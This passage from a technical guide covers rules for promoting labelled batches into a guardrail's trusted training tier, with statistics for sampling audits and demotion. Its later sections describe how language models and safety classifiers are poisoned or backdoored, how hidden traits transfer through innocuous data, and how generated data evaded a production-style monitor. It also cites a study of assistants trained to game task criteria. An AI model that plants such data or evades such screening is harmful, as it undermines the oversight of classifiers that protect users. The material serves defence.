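An audit can show how many labels in a batch are wrong, but somebody still has to decide whether that number is low enough to move the batch up a tier. If people decide case by case, the standard will probably slip whenever a project is short of data. It is safer to write down a rule before anyone sees the results. The rule should settle five things:

- the unit that moves, either one record or a whole batch
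- the evidence it needs
- the share of wrong labels it may contain
- who approves the move
- what would reverse it

A single record can move up once qualified reviewers have checked it, or once someone has settled whatever made it unresolved. A batch can move up after reviewers check a random sample, but the developer is then relying on an estimated error rate, since most of the labels haven't been reviewed. Such a batch can reasonably join the trusted tier for training, with a note that it was promoted by sampling. It shouldn't supply records for the trusted test set, where every label needs its own review.

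Statisticians have good answers to the questions about evidence and permitted error. Applying their methods to guardrail tiers is an inference, and so are the rules below about approval and reversal.

### PAC labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to combine machine and expert labels so that few of the final labels are wrong. Every record starts with a machine label and a score for how uncertain the machine is. The developer chooses a permitted error ε, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance α of exceeding it, which might also be 5%. PAC labelling then has four steps:

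1. Draw a random sample of the records and have experts label them.
2. For each possible uncertainty cut-off, count the machine's mistakes on sampled records at or below it. Divide by the size of the *whole* sample, and compute an upper confidence limit.
3. Start with the records the machine is most certain about, and raise the cut-off until the upper limit first exceeds ε.
4. Keep the machine labels below that point and send everything else to experts.

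Suppose the sample has 1,000 records and ε is 5%. A simple upper limit is *p* + 1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000), where *p* is the share of mistakes. With 39 mistakes this gives 4.9%, and with 40 it gives just over 5%. The developer can therefore go through the sample from the most certain record to the least certain and put the cut-off just before the machine's fortieth mistake.

The procedure guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that no more than a share ε of the finished dataset has a wrong label. Raising the cut-off can only add machine mistakes, so there is some point *u*\* where the true error first exceeds ε, and any cut-off at or below *u*\* is safe. The procedure can go past *u*\* only if its upper confidence limit there is ε or less. Since the true error at *u*\* is above ε, the limit at that one point would have to be wrong, which happens with probability at most α.

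The method can therefore try thousands of cut-offs without the usual correction for multiple tests, but it has to stop at the first failure. A developer who kept going to look for a later cut-off that passes would lose the guarantee.

The error stays within its limit even if the uncertainty scores are inaccurate. If the scores are useless, the machine's mistakes turn up early and experts have to label nearly everything.

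### What it saved

Candès and colleagues tested the method on labels from GPT-4o, whose output also included a confidence level for each one. They set both ε and α to 5% and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The saving is the share of records that no expert had to label. The error for PAC labelling is the level that 95% of runs did not exceed.

| Task | Error, machine labels alone | PAC labelling: saving, error | Fixed 10% cut-off: saving, error | Fixed 5% cut-off: saving, error |
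|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8%, 4.1% | 17.8%, 3.0% | 8.4%, 1.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1%, 4.6% | 62.5%, 10.1% | 25.1%, 0.8% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1%, 3.8% | 50.4%, 7.1% | 2.7%, 0.1% |

With a fixed cut-off, a developer accepts every label above some stated confidence. Accepting labels with less than 10% uncertainty broke the 5% target on two of the three tasks. A 5% cut-off met the target on all three tasks but saved almost nothing on misinformation. The developer would have needed some expert labels to know which cut-off suited each task.

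Better uncertainty scores increase the savings. If a model is overconfident about some sources and underconfident about others, experts check many labels that are right. Correcting GPT-4o's scores separately for five groups of news outlets raised the saving on political bias from 13.7% to 16.7%.

Adding a second model helped much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8.4% on the same task, but a router that chose between it and GPT-4o for each article saved 41.6%. The router learned from a small set of articles with expert labels. It considered each model's confidence as well as its accuracy, because a model that is always right but never confident would send every record to the experts. The researchers also trained a new uncertainty score alongside the router, so the second model may not account for all of the improvement.

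*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to three sources, using two cut-offs to divide the records among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the cost of labelling by 78.5% while keeping the error below 5%. That was a fairly easy case, because the same two models were wrong on only 6.6% and 5.2% of those problems in tests by Huang and colleagues.

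### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, including the records that experts labelled, so a much larger share of the machine labels that the developer keeps can be wrong. In the example with 1,000 sampled records, suppose the fortieth mistake is the 200th record in order of certainty. The developer then keeps machine labels for about a fifth of the dataset, and about a fifth of those labels are wrong.

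The published results show the same effect. With the fixed 10% cut-off, errors on political bias amounted to 3.0% of all articles, well within the target. But GPT-4o labelled only 17.8% of the articles, so about one in six of its labels were wrong, even though its reported confidence in each was over 90%.

For a guardrail, averaging over classes is an even bigger problem. If only 2% of prompts are harmful, PAC labelling with a 5% error target would accept every label from a machine that labels everything safe with high confidence. The developer should therefore run the procedure separately for each label source and each machine label (safe or harmful), with a much lower ε for records labelled safe.

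The chance that at least one group exceeds its limit grows with the number of groups, as in the category comparisons earlier. Setting α to 0.5% for each of ten groups keeps that chance at 5% or less, but requires more expert labels.

The guarantee also assumes that the expert's label is correct. Where two experts often disagree, as they do on borderline harm, "at most 5% wrong" means only that at most 5% of the labels differ from what these particular experts would have chosen.

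The result holds only for the dataset the sample came from, because the proof treats only the choice of sample as random. A cut-off chosen on January's batch is not guaranteed to work on February's. Zeng and colleagues do give a guarantee for new records, but only if the records come from the same distribution and the labelling models haven't changed. A new model version or a rewritten labelling prompt therefore requires a new sample.

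### Controlling the error among accepted labels

A developer who plans to train on the machine labels alone cares about how many of *those* are wrong. Huang and colleagues address this with a method they call Conformal Labeling, which also starts with a random sample that experts label. It uses the machine's known mistakes in that sample to estimate how many other mistakes would get past a given cut-off:

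estimated error = (share of known mistakes below the cut-off) × (total mistakes expected in the batch) / (records below the cut-off)

Suppose the machine mislabels 10% of the sample, so a batch of 10,000 records should contain about 1,000 mistakes. If 20% of the known mistakes lie below a cut-off, accepting every record below it would let in about 200 wrong labels. If 5,000 records lie below it, the estimated error is 200/5,000, or 4%. The method accepts as many records as it can while keeping this estimate within the target, with a small adjustment for the size of the sample.

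This controls the average error over many repetitions, so a single run can exceed the target. On a set of exam questions with a 10% target and 1,000 expert labels, 48% of runs exceeded the target, but nine in ten had an error of at most 11.4%. With only ten expert labels, nine in ten had an error of at most 21.4%. PAC labelling offers more certainty about a single run, but it controls a different quantity. When Huang and colleagues ran it on the same questions with ε and α at 10%, the error among the accepted labels was 11.9%. On a set of photographs, it was 18.5%.

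Conformal Labeling has the same weakness with subgroups. On the exam questions, the error for the machine learning subject was above the target, although the overall error was not. Running the method separately for each subject fixed this.

In one test, a moderate change in the data raised the error only slightly. Researchers took expert labels for ordinary photographs and applied the method to artificially brightened ones. The error rose from 5.0% to at most 5.9% with a 5% target, and from about 10% to 11.8% with a 10% target. But brightening lowers a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so many wrong labels fall below the cut-off. New slang that a labeller misreads with full confidence would probably raise the error more.

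Both methods keep the labelling model fixed, whereas an older approach, threshold-based auto-labelling, retrains it in rounds. In each round, the developer trains a classifier on the human labels so far, uses separate human-labelled validation records to find a safe confidence cut-off, and accepts the machine labels above it. People then label a few of the remaining records for the next round. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) concludes that even a seemingly bad model can label a reasonable share of the data accurately if its confidence scores are good. However, checking the cut-off can require a large amount of human-labelled validation data, which reduces the amount of human labelling saved.

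Conformal Labeling did less well when Huang and colleagues used it in this kind of loop. On images of handwritten digits, its error was 5.6% against a target of 5%, while Colander, a threshold-based method that adds a safety margin, had an error of 3.5%. Conformal Labeling labeled more of the images, 94% compared with 84%. The researchers suggest two reasons for the excess error. Retraining and picking new records may have left the validation data unlike the remaining images, and keeping the average error within 5% in each round doesn't keep it within 5% across all rounds combined.

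### Labels that keep arriving

Guardrail data usually arrives in batches that differ. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026; not the Zhang who led the BoxWRENCH study) studied this problem in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, using microscope slides where a model proposes a type for each cell. They divided one slide of over 100,000 cells into 206 regions and ordered them as a pathologist might view them. The mix of cell types and the model's scores for the correct type both varied a lot between regions, sometimes abruptly, so a cut-off set on the early regions would have been unreliable on later ones.

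CARED, a method from Zhang and colleagues, gives each cell a list of plausible types and accepts the label automatically if the list has at most one entry. Experts also review a random 10% of every batch. If the correct type is missing from too many lists in that sample, CARED makes later lists longer, so fewer cells skip review. Zhang and colleagues proved that this keeps the error within its target in the long run, no matter how the data or the model changes. In their experiments the target was 10%, and up to 70% of cells skipped expert review.

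CARED controls errors only in the long run, which is a limitation for training data. After a bad batch, it becomes stricter with later batches but does not remove the wrong labels it has already accepted. A guardrail developer would have to demote the bad batch afterwards. Rare classes also need their own error control, which CARED can provide.

| Method | What it keeps within the target | What it relies on |
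|---|---|---|
| PAC labelling | Wrong labels as a share of the whole dataset, with a chosen probability | A random expert sample from that dataset |
| Conformal Labeling | Wrong labels as a share of accepted ones, on average | A sample from the same population and a fixed labeller |
| Threshold-based auto-labelling | Estimated error among accepted labels in each round | Plenty of human-labelled validation data |
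| CARED | Wrong accepted labels as a share of the whole stream, in the long run | A random expert sample from every batch |

PAC labelling by class and source is the best fit for promoting one finished batch, provided the developer also calculates the error among the accepted labels. Ongoing random review suits a labeller that runs every day.

### Judging a batch by its effect

A developer can also test how a batch affects the classifier. The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described a defence for spam filters called Reject On Negative Impact in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They wanted to stop attackers from teaching a filter to treat normal mail as spam by sending it emails full of ordinary words.

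Researchers tested each message by training a spam filter on 20 emails, with and without the message added. They counted how many of 50 other emails the filter got wrong in each case and averaged the difference over five random draws. Each broad attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack email without any false alarms. However, the experiment was small, and the threshold was based on the same results used to evaluate it.

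The defence failed against attacks aimed at a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The validation emails contained nothing like the target, so validation didn't reveal the damage. The same would happen with a guardrail if a batch mislabelled a kind of slang that never appears in the trusted records.

The practical way to test a guardrail's training data is in batches, using the with-and-without comparison described earlier. A single record among 100,000 makes no visible difference, unlike one email among 20.

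The pass mark should limit how much harm the batch could be doing. Finding no statistically significant harm isn't enough, because a small test set will almost never show any. Suppose a batch causes 14 new misses among 1,000 harmful test records and fixes 10 old ones. The miss rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about √24/1,000, or 0.5 points. The developer can be 95% confident that the true increase is below about 1.2 points, and can compare that bound with a limit chosen in advance.

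A batch shouldn't be promoted just because training on it gave good results, since even inaccurate labels can help when trusted records are scarce. Such a batch is useful as weakly labelled data and should stay in that tier. Bad results, however, are a good reason to reject a batch.

### Filtering by influence in SafeLens

Retraining for every record takes too much computation, but a developer can estimate each record's effect from gradients, which show how the model's weights would change to fit a record better. If a training record and a validation record would change the weights in similar ways, learning the first should also help with the second. *SafeLens*, the video guardrail mentioned earlier, relies on this estimate. The paper describes a filter that keeps a training video only if its average influence is positive on validation videos of the same class and isn't negative on the validation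 set as a whole.

The filter removed about 60% of the public SafeWatch videos and left 48,337. Training on these instead of the full public set raised the guardrail's average accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7% on a separate test set. Training on a random subset of the same size and class mix gave an accuracy 3.7 points lower than training on the filtered set, so the gain came from which videos the filter kept.

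It is harder to judge how much good data the filter removed. Two annotators independently labelled 100 of the remaining videos, and their labels agreed with the originals almost as well as with each other (a kappa of 0.87 and 0.86, against 0.89). The researchers report no such check of the removed videos and acknowledge that some may have been labelled correctly. The filter removed 80% of the violent videos but only 27% of those showing illegal activities. The finished guardrail classified 66% of violent test videos correctly, compared with 80% for its base model before any fine-tuning. A simpler fine-tuned version also dropped, to 69%, so the filter may not be the cause.

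A low influence score is a reason to have someone review the record, especially in a rare category, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong.

### When a model approves its own labels

Another weakness of the SafeLens filter is that the researchers computed its influence scores with a model they had fine-tuned on the same noisy videos they were scoring. The separate validation set reduces this problem, but any mistake common to both sets could get through the filter.

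The problem is worse when a guardrail approves labels for its own training. For example, it might classify a slang request for a drug as harmless with 97% confidence. A rule that accepts labels above 95% confidence then adds the request to the training data as "safe". The next version is trained on it, becomes more confident, and accepts more requests of the same kind. The reported confidence rises each time without any new evidence about what the slang means.

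Such approval adds as little evidence as the duplicated labeller's vote in the earlier example. If a labeller is right 90% of the time, agreement from an equally accurate independent reviewer raises the chance that its label is correct to about 98.8%, while agreement from the same model leaves it at about 90%.

Circular approval can be less obvious than this. An earlier version of the guardrail may have supplied the labels, as in Nemotron's multilingual data. Reviewers may see only the records that the model labeled with low confidence, so they never see its high-confidence mistakes. They may also see the model's label before giving their own. Worst of all, someone may add promoted machine labels to the trusted set that decides the next promotion.

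The most important remedy is to have experts label a random sample that the model has no part in choosing. This makes it possible to measure how often even a self-labelling guardrail is wrong. The measurement is valid only if the model's labels and uncertainty scores are final before anyone draws the sample, and if the model has never trained on the sample. Each retrained version needs a fresh sample.

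Other remedies help less. Splitting the data in half, as Qwen3Guard's developers did, doesn't remove a misunderstanding present in both halves. A second model from another company may catch some of the first model's mistakes, but it will make many of the same ones.

Training on a model's own accepted labels isn't always harmful. Huang and colleagues tried it on artificial data with three types of classifier, each first trained on 2,000 correct labels. Adding the accepted labels raised accuracy by 4.7, 2.6 and 0.3 points. However, choosing those labels required another 2,000 correct labels, and the experiment didn't test whether training on these additional correct labels would have worked better.

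### A complete rule for one batch

The following rule is for a hypothetical batch of 20,000 prompts from an outside supplier. A language model has labelled 18,000 of them safe and 2,000 harmful under the current policy. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project should choose its own based on how much harm a missed harmful prompt could do.

| Gate | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The supplier's identity, a file that matches the supplier's signed original, and a search for variants of trusted test records | Identity and file confirmed, all variants removed |
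| Records labelled harmful | 400 chosen at random, each judged by two reviewers who can't see the label | At most 12 wrong |
| Records labelled safe | 1,500 chosen at random and judged in the same way | At most 2 wrong |
| Effect | The guardrail trained with and without the batch, using three random seeds, and tested on 1,000 trusted harmful prompts | At 95% confidence, at most 2 points more missed harm with every seed |
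| Approval | All the results above, plus the reviewers' notes on every error | Signature of someone who didn't supply, label or train on the batch |

The pass marks for the two samples come from the same kind of calculation as in the previous section. If 5% of the "harmful" labels were wrong, a sample of 400 would have less than a 5% chance of containing 12 or fewer errors. For the "safe" labels, the corresponding error rate is 0.5%, or 90 harmful prompts among all those labelled "safe". With about 1,900 harmful prompts correctly labelled, the labeller would have missed fewer than one in twenty of all harmful prompts.

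The sampling tests don't need a correction for multiple groups because a batch has to pass every gate, and a batch that breaks one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate for that limit. Good batches will sometimes fail. If 0.1% of the "safe" labels are wrong, the batch passes the gate for those labels about 81% of the time.

If two reviewers can't settle a label, the label counts as an error and the record becomes unresolved. For the effect gate, the developer sets both versions of the guardrail to flag the same share of harmless prompts. The 1,000 harmful prompts come from a trusted set reserved for promotion decisions, not from the final test set.

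The approver, or software under the approver's control, picks the random samples after the supplier has delivered the final labels. Nobody may draw a second sample just because the first one failed. A batch exactly at a limit has about a 5% chance of passing on one try, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three tries. After a failure, the team must fix or remove something and then start again with new samples.

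These checks require about 63 hours of review if each judgement takes a minute. Having two people read all 20,000 prompts would take about 670 hours.

The batch may pass and still contain a small cluster of consistent mistakes. Suppose 20 harmful prompts use the same slang and the labeller marked them all safe. If the other safe labels are right, there is a 77% chance that the sample includes no more than two of the 20 and the batch passes. This is why the approver gets notes on every error. If a reviewer has found one such prompt, somebody should search the whole batch for the same wording before it is approved.

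If the batch passes every check, the 1,900 reviewed records become trusted in their own right, and the others join the trusted tier as "promoted by sample". If the origin check fails, the batch stays out of the trusted tier even if its labels are accurate. If only the effect gate fails, the batch also stays out, but the labels may be fine and the batch may contain too much of one kind of text, so the team should find the cause before discarding anything.

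### Demotion triggers

The evidence for a promotion can go out of date. Four kinds of event should lead to a new decision.

| Trigger | What moves | Where it goes | How it can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy changes | Records that the changed clause could affect | Weakly labelled | Review under the new policy |
| A labeller fails | Its records on the affected topic or language | Weakly labelled | A new audit by class |
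| Someone compromises a source | Everything from it since the last verified copy | Out of training | A match with a clean copy |
| Reviewers disagree about a label | That record and its close variants | Unresolved | A ruling by a senior reviewer |

A policy change may affect only part of a tier. If a developer rewrites the clause on drug dosage, the labels on death threats are unaffected. Keeping the old label with its policy version also lets the developer return to the earlier policy.

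Labeller failure is easy to miss, because a model can change without notice and its output will look the same. A small monthly check helps. Suppose reviewers read 100 random records from each source, and six or more errors set off an alarm. A source that is normally wrong 2% of the time will cause a false alarm in about 1.5% of months. If its error rate rises to 10%, that month's check will set off the alarm about 94% of the time. Over a year, a source that stays at 2% still has about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm, so an alarm should lead to a full audit before any demotion. Because the check measures only a source's overall error rate, it could easily miss a rise limited to one rare category.

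A compromised source is more urgent. If the developer reasonably suspects one, they should remove its records from training and investigate afterwards. Moving the records to the weakly labelled tier wouldn't be enough, because the guardrail trains on that tier too. Waiting for the error rate to rise would be a mistake, since planted records can have correct labels.

A new complaint about a record should lead to a review, and only a reviewer's doubt should demote the record. If any complaint could demote a record, somebody who wanted to make the guardrail worse at catching a certain kind of attack could object to every example of it. Several disputes about similar texts may mean that the policy is unclear, in which case rewriting it will help more than judging the records one by one.

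Demotion should generally take less evidence than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion usually only adds some review time. The exception is a rare category of harm, where a demotion may remove most of the trusted examples of one kind of attack from training. In that case, the developer should find replacements quickly and test the guardrail on that category before releasing a new version.

Under the inheritance rule, demoting an item also demotes its translations, paraphrases and synthetic variants. The developer relies on its lineage records to find all of these and the models trained on them.

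## Why deliberate poisoning needs different safeguards

The promotion rules limit how many labels in a batch may be wrong. This catches careless annotators and weak labellers because their mistakes are usually common enough to show up in a sample. An attacker who plants records can do damage with far fewer wrong labels than the rules allow, and sometimes with none.

### Average error and chosen records

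A 5% limit on wrong labels allows 1,650 mistakes in a training set of 33,000 records. If the mistakes fall at random, correct labels outnumber them by about 19 to 1 in every kind of text, which is why classifiers cope well with random noise. An attacker who plants 32 mislabelled records uses only about a fiftieth of the allowance. But if all 32 share a feature that no other record has, the classifier has no correctly labelled examples of that kind of text to learn from.

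Average accuracy on a test set doesn't reveal the damage either, because the attacker also chooses what to send once the classifier is in use. As with the targeted attacks on the spam filter, the test set probably contains nothing like the attacker's requests, so a classifier could get 99% of the test set right and still let every one of those requests through.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of mathematical guarantee against poisoning. A distributional guarantee covers average accuracy, assuming that the test data resembles the clean training data. A pointwise guarantee ensures that the classifier's answer to one particular input stays the same if an attacker changes up to a given number of training records, and only this kind helps against someone who chooses the input.

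### How few records can be enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly as a share of the training data, which implied that bigger datasets were safer. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

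The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to install a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the input contains a certain feature. A hundred documents weren't enough at any model size, but 250 were, though the effect was weaker in the smallest model. Those 250 documents were about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller models made little difference to how many poisoned documents they had to be trained on before the backdoor appeared. The researchers trained 72 models, three for each configuration, so the results are unlikely to be due to luck.

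However, it is easy to make a model produce gibberish. The researchers note that earlier work had more difficulty making models write insecure code or bypass their safeguards, and they don't know whether the pattern holds in models with more than 13 billion parameters. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which is more than the experiment showed.

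Attackers can also poison guardrails. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a few dozen mislabelled examples can be enough to compromise a safety classifier if someone with access adds them to its fine-tuning set. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a pipeline expands user-submitted attacks into training data, an attacker can corrupt it by poisoning about 1% of the resulting set.

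The inheritance rule keeps such generated records out of the trusted tier, but a guardrail that trains on the weak tier will still learn from them.

### What a random audit would find

If somebody has planted 32 of the 33,000 records in a set, a random sample of *n* records misses all 32 with a probability of about (1 − *n*/33,000)³². The table also shows the result for a set ten times as large with the same 32 planted records.

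| Records reviewed | Chance of including a planted record, 33,000 in set | Chance with 330,000 in set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 2,950 | 95% | 25% |

If an attacker needs the same number of records after a dataset grows tenfold, the attack takes no more work, but auditing the dataset takes ten times as much.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every planted record they check. If they recognise only half, they need about 5,900 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If they recognise one in ten, they need about 29,500, which is nearly the whole set. Where the planted labels are correct, as in the cooking questions example earlier, reviewers who read records one at a time may recognise none.

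A reviewer can also correct a planted record without realising it was planted. If 2% of the other labels are wrong, a sample of 2,950 contains about 59 ordinary mistakes and three planted ones. A team that only fixes these 62 will leave the other 29 planted records in place. Somebody has to compare the errors and check whether several share a source or an unusual feature.

Sampling each contributor's records separately is much more efficient. If all 32 planted records arrived in one supplier's batch of 500, a random sample of 50 records from that batch would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can spread the records over many accounts.

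### Why dilution is not a safeguard

Adding clean records may not offset planted ones. Extra clean text did little to weaken the backdoor in the 2025 experiments, and it can even make a hidden effect stronger, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned one particular name. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts without that name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never when it didn't. Training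 on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

Another of their experiments is closer to a guardrail because it used a classifier, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers put a mark on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". After training on these and on correctly labelled images of other digits, the network misclassified 9.8% of marked images of those other digits as sevens. Adding 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase depended on which digits the clean images showed, not on how many were added.

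Clarke and colleagues also tested harmful behaviour, using examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for its tasks. The untrained Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 6.7% after training on those examples alone, and to 15.7% after training on a mixture with 80% clean examples. This increase appeared only under instructions like those in the poisoned examples. With ordinary instructions, the rate stayed near the untrained model's.

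Their explanation is that all the poisoned examples have two things in common, the task and the distinguishing feature, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden trait. It takes a smaller change to the model to link the trait to the task, and ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the trait stays out of sight. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule out the task, which leaves the feature. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the feature:

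*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

Here *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly the model resists each link. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% with no clean data, 37% with 1,000 matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000. With unrelated clean data, *L* stays at 3%. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness of 76% to the observed 72% is not evidence for the model.

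The effect occurs only if the poisoned examples have a feature that the clean ones lack. Removing the names from the number experiment, for example, reduced the rate to zero. The clean data must also be at least partly similar to the poisoned data, and there must be enough poisoned examples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B when the clean set had 100,000. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models and data that the researchers had constructed. Nearly all of these experiments trained only a small add-on to the model (LoRA) instead of all its weights.

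Clean data can also weaken the effect of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples nearly eliminated a hidden preference. In their experiments, adding more clean data lowered the rate once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. A developer usually can't tell in advance which effect will be stronger.

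Trusted records are often the kind of clean, similar data that could bring out a hidden effect, so a supplier's batch might look harmless when a team trains on it alone but become harmful once added to the trusted tier. The with-and-without comparison should use the full training mixture, though it can still miss a backdoor if none of the test prompts contain the feature that triggers it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates, before mixing data, but they haven't tested this.

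### Traits in data that looks unrelated

The German experiment builds on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The answer is sometimes cats, although the student's training data never mentioned animals.

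*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) says the original result required the teacher and student to share a base model, the pretrained model each was built from. Later tests mostly indicate that this matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, which belong to different model families.

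In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than transfer within the same model. In one family of small models, 97% of students trained on numbers from their own base model showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and were trained on data in a different order, 19% of students met that bar, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

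The effect can also be fragile. In tests by Nief and colleagues, the student showed a preference for wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. The preference disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when training all the weights of a small model. Clarke and colleagues also found it with full training, although in most of their runs the transfer faded with longer training.

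Reading the records more carefully might not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, so that no number depended on the ones around it. The random numbers retained 40% to 92% of the effect in one model family, and 5% to 36% in another. Where the effect survived, the signal was in how often each number appeared across thousands of lists, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single list.

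None of these experiments tested a guardrail. But a guardrail fine-tuned from the same base model that writes its synthetic data would meet the main condition for transfer, so a compromised generator might pass its trait to the classifier even if every label were correct. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample. Using a generator from a different model family is a reasonable extra precaution, although a backdoor written openly into the data would still pass between any two models.

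### Data that passes screening

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening can keep harmful data out. They had Claude produce fine-tuning data meant to make a small research model misaligned and to get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic runs in production, and Claude succeeded given enough attempts.

The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided. Claude could practise against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. An outsider who submits a single batch without seeing the monitor's verdict has a much harder task, so the result applies more directly to an insider or to any supplier who can keep resubmitting until a batch passes.

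Repeated attempts help an attacker even if the attacker learns nothing from each rejection. If a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each harmful batch, independently of the others, an attacker with 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A developer should therefore count rejected submissions against the source that sent them and limit how many times that source can try again. Banerjee and Aarne also advise keeping the details of data filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can design data to pass it.

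### Controlling who can change the data

Restricting write access reduces the number of people and programs that can plant poisoned data. Bowers and colleagues suggest that AI companies restrict internal access to their classifiers' fine-tuning data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can silently overwrite, periodic checks that files haven't changed, and approval by more than one person for every change to a dataset. They also recommend requiring this approval for changes to the filters, since someone who weakens a filter can let poisoned data in without touching the dataset.

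Access control doesn't stop harmful data that arrives by an approved route. A scraper with permission to write to the weak tier will import whatever a website contains. Access control also doesn't stop a person who has legitimate access and bad intentions, so a second person should review each change. That review should cover relabelling, deletion and promotion as well as new records, because relabelling 32 existing records could do as much harm as adding 32.

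Two-person review works best on small changes. If a change has 32 records, the second person can read them all. If the same 32 records are part of a change of 5,000 and the second person samples 100, there is a 48% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Large imports should therefore be split by source and each part sampled separately. The approvals also have to come from two different people, since one person with two accounts, or an attacker with a stolen account, could supply both.

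Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these controls slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Keeping the trusted tier small makes strict review practical for the records that matter most. The weak tier can also contain poisoned data, so it needs at least access control and automated checks.

### Automated review of every record

A program can check all 33,000 records, which removes the risk that a sample will miss the planted ones. Suppose a reviewing model flags 90% of planted records and 2% of the others. It would flag about 29 of the 32 planted records and about 660 harmless ones, and reviewers could read all of these in about 12 hours at a minute each. They would still have to recognise the planted records.

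The 90% figure is also misleading if the planted records share a design, because the model will then tend to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Bowers and colleagues mention exhaustive automated review as a possible defence but leave testing it to future work. Developers can test a reviewing program by planting their own known-bad samples, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, and removing them before training. This test shows whether the program still catches familiar attacks, but not whether it would catch a new one.

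Filters protect small, curated datasets better than huge ones. Banerjee and Aarne consider a language model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much poison, but it would still make up only 0.00029% of the data. Now suppose an attacker needs 32 poisoned records to survive filtering in a guardrail set of 33,000. With a weaker filter that removes 99% of planted records, the attacker would have to submit about 3,200, or nearly a tenth of the set, and a developer would probably notice that many. The calculation assumes that the filter misses records at random, which won't be true if the attacker has designed them to pass it.

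### Caps on each source

A cap limits how much of the training data can come from one supplier, account or website. The case for it is an inference from the poisoning results, which also suggest setting the cap as a number of records rather than a percentage. In a set of 33,000 records, a 1% limit allows 330 from each source, about ten times the 32 in the example.

The cap on each person's training records has to include every variant generated from their submissions. If a pipeline turns each user submission into ten records, an attacker needs only four submissions to reach 40 records.

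Caps are only useful if extra identities are hard to get. They suit contracted suppliers and named annotators but do little when one person can create many free accounts. For anonymous submissions, a developer could put a single cap on the whole channel, but the classifier would then be slower to learn from new attacks that users report. A tight cap on a good supplier would also discard useful data. Nobody knows the right cap, because the amount of poison needed varies with the model and the behaviour.

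### Training on separate partitions

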